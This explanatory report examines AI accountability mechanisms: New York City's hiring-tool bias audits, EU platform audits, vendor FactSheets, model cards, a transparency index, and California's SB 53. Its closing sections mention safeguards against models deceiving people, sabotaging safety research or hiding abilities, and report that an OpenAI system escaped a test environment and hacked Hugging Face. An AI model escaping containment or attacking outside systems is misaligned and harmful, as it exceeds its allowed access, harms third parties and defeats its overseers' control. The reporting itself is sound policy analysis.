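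The finding that 70% of the ratios could be that low assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to the same group, which the researchers consider unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the uncertainty by reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced, but the law doesn't require this.

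#### Test data

An auditor may use *historical data*, which come from employers' use of the tool, or *test data*, which come from anywhere else. The rules allow test data when there aren't enough historical data for a statistically meaningful audit. This exception is sensible for a new tool, but the test data may not resemble data from real applicants.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the rest had used. In some audits, applicants' scores came from a random number function. Such scores tend to show no bias however the tool treats people, because the tool didn't produce them. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate. During the rule-making, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had described the law as making employers account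 for how their systems treat the "actual population of job seekers", which an audit of random numbers can't do.

#### Pooled data

An auditor using historical data can combine data from several employers that use the same tool. This helps a small employer that has too few applicants for a useful audit, but it can also hide discrimination at one employer behind fair results at the others, as in the earlier example of the vendor with two clients. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted the audit.

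They also found apparently identical results in reports from different employers. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include some of the same calculations. DCI Consulting Group, the firm HireVue had hired after its earlier audit by ORCAA, carried out all the audits with duplicates. The rules allow employers to pool their data, so the duplicates aren't evidence of wrongdoing. But an applicant to JetBlue who read the airline's audit could easily assume that the figures described JetBlue's own hiring.

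Some companies made sweeping claims despite these gaps. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group or say whether any data were missing. Another auditor "passed" tools for which most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no tool that it had failed. The law made this kind of audit-washing easier by requiring an audit without defining a good result.

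### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have caught some of these problems. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that its enforcement was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the audits that 32 companies posted and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

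The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. Even if every call had gone through, complaints would have revealed few violations, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that an employer used a tool. When Wright and colleagues published their study in 2024, they knew of no complaints. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

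The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures for handling cases and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector who sees how recruiters use a score can judge whether the employer was right to call itself exempt. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advised employers to expect stronger enforcement. The firm sells these audits, so it benefits when employers take the law seriously.

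The department has more capacity than it had during the period the Comptroller examined. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has increased the department's budget and staff, and that the department has a new research and analytics division and counts automated decisions among its priorities. In the autumn of 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. None of these steps penalises anyone under Local Law 144 or changes what its audits must measure.

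Federal policy has weakened one of the consequences the city was counting on. The EEOC was the obvious agency to act on a bad impact ratio, but it has stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases under the presidential order of April 2025 mentioned earlier. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before this change, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the new policy attacks one of the few existing protections against biased hiring tools. Applicants may still sue, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* predicts that recent changes to New York State's human rights law will encourage disparate-impact claims. Employers with poor audits therefore still have a reason to keep them private.

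### Did the law at least make employers measure bias?

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that it made some employers measure something they had ignored. Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change the industry by making employers ask what their tools do and whether they need them. In their survey, one employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

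The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed saw similar effects. Some clients insisted at first that the data behind a bad result must be wrong, but eventually accepted the result. Others supplied full data only after a first test indicated a problem. One auditor said the work had given staff a shared document about the AI system and a sense that they could influence how the company used it. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. These auditors sell audits and related services, so they may overstate the benefits. Their accounts are still plausible, because a company can't knowingly correct a disparity in selection rates it has never calculated.

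The public also gained a record that didn't exist before 2023. Gerchick and colleagues have published the results of all 116 audits as a dataset that researchers and lawmakers can use. This dataset revealed the random scores and missing data.

But the defence works only where the audit measured the employer's own decisions. An employer may learn nothing about its own hiring from pooled results, and it learns nothing about the tool from made-up scores. The published audits are also a poor basis for judging whether hiring has become fairer. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the newer reports appeared to reuse data from the same period. If an employer gives up its software, the law doesn't require anyone to measure whether the human recruiters who take over are more or less biased.

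Local Law 144's audits are partly performative by the test set out earlier. They can produce adverse findings, and about half of them did, but no one has to respond to those findings. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Amendments to its human rights law that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

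New York could make its audits much more informative even without setting a pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, that the city publish all audits in one place, and that auditors report results at the cut-off scores employers actually use. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. That would cost employers more and cover some tools that barely affect who gets hired. But whether a tool needs an audit would then depend on what the software does, which an inspector can check, rather than on the employer's description of how its recruiters decide.

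## What have the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms achieved?

New York's law requires employers to publish a few ratios for each hiring tool, and a city agency with little expertise enforces it. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes much further by requiring the largest online platforms to have an auditor check their compliance with almost all of its obligations. The European Commission can act on the results by ordering changes and fining a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

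### How Article 37 works

Article 37 of the Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The first round of audits covered 19 services, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X, Amazon's store and Wikipedia. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties such as explaining why it removed posts, labelling adverts and protecting children. Two other duties are much broader. Article 34 requires each company to assess the *systemic risks* of its service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and public health, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them.

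These audits are a test case for AI auditing because platforms use AI for much of what they cover. Recommender systems choose which posts people see, and other models flag posts for removal, estimate users' ages and match adverts to people. The law gives auditors access to data about these systems and requires auditors to have the technical skill to examine them. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will also have to commission these audits.

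Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards: the auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Under the law, these auditors count as independent, but in the terms introduced earlier, their audits are second-party.

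The auditor needs reasonable assurance for each conclusion, and gives every duty a separate grade:

| Grade | Meaning | Effect on the overall opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied | None |
| Positive with comments | It complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the platform's own benchmarks | Makes the overall opinion qualified, unless another grade is negative |
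| Negative | It did not comply | Makes the overall opinion negative |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to decide, and must explain why | Auditors differ |

If the auditor's overall opinion is less than positive, the platform has one month to prepare an *audit implementation report* that responds to the auditor's recommendations. It may reject them if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a penalty, because the Commission must establish a breach itself before it can fine the platform.

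### Poor overall opinions and favourable findings

The platforms published the first audit reports at the end of 2024. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*. Wikipedia, which hired a small specialist firm called Holistic AI, was the only service whose auditor had no substantive criticism. The other 18 services received negative or qualified opinions, or no opinion at all.

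The grades for individual duties were much better. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 72% were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative. KPMG has an interest in showing that these audits work, because it sells them and TikTok was one of its clients.

Both results are possible because a single negative grade makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose that a platform has 80 duties and a 97% chance of passing each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of passing all 80 is:

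0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09

About 91% of such platforms would receive a negative opinion. Readers therefore can't tell from the overall opinion whether a platform sends some notices late or ignores a serious danger to children.

Auditors also gave most of their negative grades for narrow duties rather than for systemic risk. Albert reviewed all 19 reports and found that most conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, which cover systemic risk, were positive, with or without comments. Only X received negative conclusions on these articles, and four other services received disclaimers.

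Some of the narrow findings were useful because they showed researchers and regulators who rely on the platforms' transparency reports that some of the figures are wrong. Auditors of Zalando, an online clothes shop, applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its published report on moderation. Booking.com had misreported how many orders it received from governments about illegal products. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems that produced its figures, so its auditors couldn't verify the figures.

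Counts of the audit findings conflict, which shows how hard the reports are to read. Zornetta lists no outright failures for Wikipedia and ten other services, while KPMG reports that Wikipedia was the only service without one.

### Criteria written by the platform

An auditor can check a published figure against the company's records, but there is no agreed measure of whether YouTube has done enough to protect elections. The Commission's detailed audit rules left auditors to define their own criteria, partly from benchmarks that the platforms supply. Holznagel found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the text of the law, adding Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and according to EY's report, "defining ambiguous terms" was Meta's responsibility.

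The law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's suspensions began at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the region concerned. Daniel Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. EY could confirm that Facebook followed its rule without assessing whether seven was too many. The public did learn the rule from the report, and Holznagel counts such disclosures among the most useful parts of the reports.

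The same habit affected the audits of systemic risk. A platform must do a risk assessment before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this but, as Albert points out, avoided deciding whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

The accounting firms have a reasonable defence. During the consultation on the audit rules, they warned that letting auditors set the criteria would make the results hard to compare and could weaken auditors' independence. The law also requires reasonable assurance about matters with few precedents, even in environmental and social reporting. Holznagel replies that the law itself is the standard, so an auditor who declines to interpret it checks the platform against the platform's own reading of the law. Holznagel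 is right, but the Commission could have made the auditors' task easier by publishing benchmarks before the first audits.

### Little testing and no opinion on the algorithms

The first round of audits only partly fits Michael Power's theory, which predicts that auditors will check a company's controls instead of its work. Zornetta found that auditors examined samples of decisions and records more often than they relied on controls. But the samples came largely from the platforms, and there was little sign that auditors had tried the services as users would.

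EY checked one duty by inspecting a submission made through Facebook's form for reporting illegal content and confirming that a receipt had arrived. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send many reports, use dummy accounts and try to get round the platforms' safeguards. Large platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember when a user chose this feed, so the user had to choose it again. Holznagel points out that EY's report did not mention this problem, which any user could have found by trying the setting.

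*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked the same rules at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube could tell minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult.

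TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid about another rule, saying it could not confirm that users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the year because it did not have evidence on every change TikTok had made to its systems. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors admitted such gaps when they reached negative conclusions, but made unsupported claims of success when their conclusions were positive. Their study covers only four reports, and the confidential versions of those reports may describe better tests.

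Auditors could have used better tests. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they sample posts both before and after moderation. In an invented example, lawyers find 100 illegal posts in a random sample of 10,000 uploads and 20 in a sample of 10,000 posts that remain after moderation, which means the platform has removed roughly 80% of the illegal posts. An auditor could repeat this in several languages to find out where moderation works worst, which a review of policies would not reveal.

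The accounting firms declined to run such tests, and in its report on YouTube, EY also gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. EY said that algorithms may behave inconsistently and may carry the biases of the people who write them. Holznagel objects that this is a reason to examine them more closely. EY did inspect some of YouTube's code and found that the main factors in its recommendations matched the published description, but an accurate description doesn't show that the system was safe.

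The audit rules partly excuse the firms, because auditors have to test algorithms only when they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance. But by 2024, whistleblowers, journalists and researchers had published plenty of reasons to doubt whether platforms had assessed their recommender systems properly.

### Silence where the Commission was investigating

The audits left the largest gaps on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, including those on systemic risk and the safety of minors. The auditors were following guidance from their industry group, the European Contact Group. They argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen, so they couldn't be sure enough to give an opinion.

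Holznagel finds no basis for this practice in Article 37. EY also confirmed that Meta had cooperated fully, so Meta had not withheld evidence that EY needed. Albert suspects that the audit firms were more worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. The audits therefore lack the auditor's judgement on the issues where a regulator suspects a breach, and because appeals can last for years, that judgement could be missing for as long.

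### How X replaced its auditor

X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, did not follow the guidance. The Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023, partly over systemic risk, but FTI's August 2024 report still reached conclusions on X's systemic risk duties, some of them negative. The report found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but X never provided it.

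FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risks. Across all the duties, Zornetta counts 72 positive conclusions for X, nine negative and two inconclusive.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. In its implementation report, it cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The last reason has some force for disputed questions, such as how to judge the speech policy, but it is a poor reason for not producing a missing assessment, since the Commission was unlikely to object to one.

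For the second round, published in November 2025, X hired the accounting firm BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and withheld conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. X received no negative grades. BDO still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations, according to KPMG, whereas EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. Readers can't tell from the grades alone which of FTI's nine criticisms X had addressed and which BDO had chosen not to judge.

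The law allows a platform to change auditors, and some other European audit rules require it, so the change doesn't prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor. But X could have predicted the result from BDO's membership of the group. Of the 19 original services, only AliExpress also switched. Zornetta cites a December 2025 FTI audit of AliExpress, which suggests that AliExpress moved in the opposite direction, from KPMG to FTI, the firm X had dropped.

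On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The fine concerned transparency, not systemic risk. The Commission found that X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts were verified, that its archive of adverts was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. FTI, the strictest auditor of the first round, had passed X on researchers' access the year before.

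The other firms' fear of being contradicted was therefore realistic. But being contradicted doesn't seem to have hurt FTI much, since it still audits Pornhub and apparently gained AliExpress as a client.

### The second and third rounds

The second round covered 23 services. Two more, the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had published no audit report by December 2025. By KPMG's count, positive grades rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The results for particular duties varied much more:

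| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content | 15% | 43% |
| Telling users the outcome of their complaints | 15% | 24% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved expert bodies | 0% | 23% |
| Publishing complete transparency reports | 31% | 22% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offering recommendations without profiling | 22% | 0% |

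The overall improvement is hard to interpret because KPMG's percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor reaches 80 conclusions and eight, or 10%, are negative. The next year the platform changes nothing, but the auditor reaches no conclusion on five of those eight. The negative rate falls to three in 75, or 4%. Something like this may have happened at X. Four services were also new to the audits, so the figures for the two years don't cover exactly the same platforms.

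Still, disclaimers can't explain all of the improvement in grades. No service received a negative grade for its recommender system in 2025, and about half had moved from "negative" to "positive with comments". Platforms had begun to publish the main factors behind their recommendations, although many still didn't explain how much weight each factor had. Disclosure improved, but that doesn't show that the recommendations became less harmful.

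Auditors remained cautious when judging how platforms handled systemic risk. On the duty to reduce these risks, they gave 30% of services a positive grade, 43% a positive grade with comments and 9% a negative one, and they reached no conclusion on 17%. Most of the comments asked for better documentation. But auditors can judge a platform's design when they choose to, as one did when it failed a platform for its endless scrolling and time-limited offers.

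*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that in the third round, most platforms compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission had issued in July 2025. This gives auditors an outside benchmark they had lacked. The platforms also paid more attention to generative AI. Google added the risks that people will use AI when thinking about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as coming from elsewhere. The Commission is investigating X over such images made by its own chatbot, Grok. Some platforms had yet to publish their reports when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December 2026, so the full pattern of grades isn't known.

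### Did the audits lead to penalties or changes?

In 2026 the Commission imposed much larger fines, of €200 million on Temu and then, in July, €550 million on AliExpress, the highest so far under the Act. Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reports that AliExpress had not done enough about unsafe and counterfeit goods. The company called the fine disproportionate. It had until 20 October to submit a plan for properly assessing and reducing its systemic risks. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had also broken the law.

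The audits appear to have contributed little to these penalties. In the first audit of AliExpress, in 2024, KPMG withheld its conclusions on the systemic-risk duties whose breach later led to the record fine. Temu had no published audit at the end of 2025. The investigation of X began before any audit existed, and FTI had approved one of the practices for which X was fined. According to KPMG, the Commission's 15 investigations up to early 2026 arose from platforms' answers to the Commission's 58 formal requests for information.

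Audit reports may have helped in ways outsiders can't see, for instance by showing officials which documents to request. Regulators do read them. In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, Scott (2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities spent a year going through the first risk assessments and audits to identify the most common risks.

There is better evidence that the audits led to modest changes. Some auditors used a special grade for faults that a platform had corrected during the audit period. Several platforms also added contact points and more languages partway through the year. Fixing a missing form or a late notice costs a large company little, so an approaching audit could plausibly prompt it.

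But the same companies also faced questions from the Commission and possible fines, so the timing doesn't prove that auditors caused the changes. Researchers could test this by comparing services just above and just below 45 million users, because the smaller ones have many of the same duties but no compulsory audit. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

Auditors have so far had less influence over changes that would affect how a platform makes money or attracts users. Pornhub is the clearest example. In 2026 FTI found, for the second year running, that the site did not adequately protect minors. The company again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI considered and rejected these arguments. It had a clear criterion and published an adverse finding, but only the Commission or a court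 can make Pornhub comply.

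## Does publishing documentation let anyone hold an AI company to account?

The platforms' auditors can inspect internal records, but most other outsiders have to rely on what a company writes about its system. A government considering buying the system should be able to get more information, since it can ask questions and buy from another company.

### What vendors tell government buyers

In 2023 a group of US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members. It created the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about what a product is for, what data trained it and how well it works. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed sheets, and vendors that want to join usually have to submit one.

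In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They scored the answers in the sheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). They also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten public officials.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on this. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy.

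The figures that vendors did give were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose the test had 900 routine questions, of which the system answered 855 (95%) correctly, and 100 difficult ones, of which it answered 45 (45%) correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 90%, but a city whose residents ask equal numbers of each would get correct answers only 70% of the time. A buyer can't work this out without knowing what was in the test, and no vendor reported results on a public dataset.

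Other vendors answered the question about performance with a selling point, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure is useful to buyers, but it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

Several vendors held back because they feared that competitors could get their answers through freedom-of-information requests. Companies that build on another firm's model often don't know what data it was trained on. These constraints are real, but neither prevents a vendor from testing its own product and reporting the error rate. The coalition gives vendors little reason to do so, because its reviewers mainly check whether a sheet is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

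### How buyers used the answers

The officials wanted different things from the sheets. One said, "I don't care about the programming," and wanted to know only how a product would solve the agency's problem. Others asked about training data, or whether a vendor would train its models on the city's own records. When the answers were too vague to judge, agencies often relied on general certificates, such as those for information security. These certificates don't show whether a particular model is accurate or biased.

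Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet is a poor evaluation tool but a useful way to start a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official can then ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the software. One official described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The researchers recommend that the coalition not certify products based on FactSheets alone, and that governments combine the sheets with testing, trial projects and independent audits.

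This argument fits Bovens's definition of accountability, which the researchers cite, because a city negotiating a contract can act as a forum. But the evidence that dialogue helps is much weaker than the evidence that disclosure is poor. Although the interviews describe some productive conversations, the study doesn't report how many officials followed up on a vague answer or rejected a product because of one. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and recruited partly from its members, who probably take FactSheets more seriously than most buyers do.

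If a vendor admits a weakness only in a private meeting with the city, residents whose benefits or permits depend on the software won't find out about it.

### Governments that don't know which AI they use

A government can't question a vendor about a tool it doesn't know its own agencies are using. In August 2026 the New York State Comptroller, whose office had criticised the enforcement of the hiring law, published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how New York City governs its own use of AI. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use and still has no complete inventory. Some of its risk assessments are voluntary, and it has no formal process for complaints from the public.

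The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. Agencies had reported more tools than before, but the total doesn't show how many they left out. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess the tools and take complaints. The city was due to create the office by June and had budgeted for six posts, but by late summer it had announced little else about it.

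Only 13 of New York State's roughly 100 agencies reported using AI in ways that could directly affect the public, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). As with the employers that posted no bias audit, outsiders can't tell whether the other agencies had nothing to report or read the state's guidelines narrowly.

### What model cards leave out

Model cards have a wider audience than FactSheets. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Anyone can download and run these models. In January 2026, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety information, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

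The safety figure overstates how much developers disclose, because a card can count towards it with only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested for this or what makes it more likely. Developers also rarely said whether they had trained a model on another model's output, so users can't tell which faults it may have inherited from the other model.

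The researchers found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and how much its card covered safety and other governance topics. Coverage depended more on the developer, and Meta and Google covered more than most. Users evidently don't avoid poorly documented models, so a developer loses little by writing a thin card. The evidence is limited because the researchers measured coverage by counting keywords, so a long card full of standard warnings could score well.

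Even a clear use policy may have little effect. Developers of open-weight models usually can't see how people use the models they download. Many also release their models under standard open-source licences that permit any use, which may override the policy. Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models but didn't mention it in the models' cards or licences.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from AI ethics guidelines. All ten described the model's data, training or test results, and six included some assessment of risk. None described protections against outside attacks. Ten cards are too few to show how common these gaps are, but five came from a group that earlier studies had praised.

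Model cards and FactSheets have nearly opposite strengths, but in both, companies mostly disclose what helps them attract users. Developers publish test scores in model cards because other developers use the scores to choose models, and vendors describe benefits in FactSheets to persuade agencies to buy.

### Why the Transparency Index fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that build large general-purpose models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities ask 100 questions about each company, such as whether it discloses the energy it used for training, and award a point for each adequate disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe three editions:

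| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched for information on the other six |

The exact average for 2025 was 40.69, which the paper's abstract gives as 40. This average isn't directly comparable with the previous year's, so the drop of almost a third doesn't mean that companies disclosed that much less.

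Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added questions on new topics and required more detail on some old ones. One new question asks whether a company discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it uses to measure the model's abilities. No company answered this adequately, which keeps scores down even if no company has become more secretive.

The companies changed too. Four were new in 2025: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Together they scored 86 of the 529 points that all 13 companies received. The nine returning companies therefore averaged:

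(529 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

So the four newcomers account for about half of the 17-point fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition dropped out, which also affects the comparison.

Companies also cooperated less. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% submitted a report in 2024, but 30% did in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they can use them to publish new information. This also explains much of the rise in scores in 2024, when companies disclosed something new on an average of about 17 questions each. A company that stops cooperating may lose points without withdrawing anything it has already published.

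Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, while Amazon's fell by only two on the same new questions, so the harder questions can't easily explain Meta's fall. Nor can a lack of cooperation, since both companies submitted reports in both years. IBM raised its score to 95, which shows that a company could still do very well.

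The Index scores companies on what they disclose rather than how they behave, so a company can earn a point for publishing a risk test that its model failed. The only consequence of a low score is embarrassment, which may have a limited effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

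### A safety policy the company has to follow

California has given some company documents legal force through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

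According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), a company must review its framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. It must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report dangers.

A company can choose most of the rules in its framework, but it then has to follow them. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

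### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over the law began within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

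OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

The parties therefore disagreed about both the rule and the model. If OpenAI did leave out the safeguards, there are four possible outcomes:

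| What the framework required | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for every model with high cybersecurity risk | Breach | Breach |
| Safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy | No breach | Breach |

OpenAI had to be right on both points. On the first, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. On the second, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

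OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, because a model that can't work for long without help has less opportunity to cause harm unnoticed. But OpenAI announced this interpretation in the same report in which it explained why it had complied, although SB 53 would have let it amend the framework first. A company that can decide what its rules mean while applying them is unlikely to find that it broke them. An outside judge could prevent this, but SB 53 gives private parties such as the Midas Project no right to sue, according to National Law Review.

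In September the Midas Project made a second complaint. OpenAI had published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet legal requirements, and in it committed to assigning each model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI's system cards gave no tiers for the next three releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

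OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control. This complaint is easier to check than the first, because anyone can look for the tiers in the system cards. If OpenAI assigned them privately, outsiders cannot tell whether it followed its framework.

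### What the attorney general has done

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. But on 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a different event, in which an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face. Bonta's investigation began after that attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

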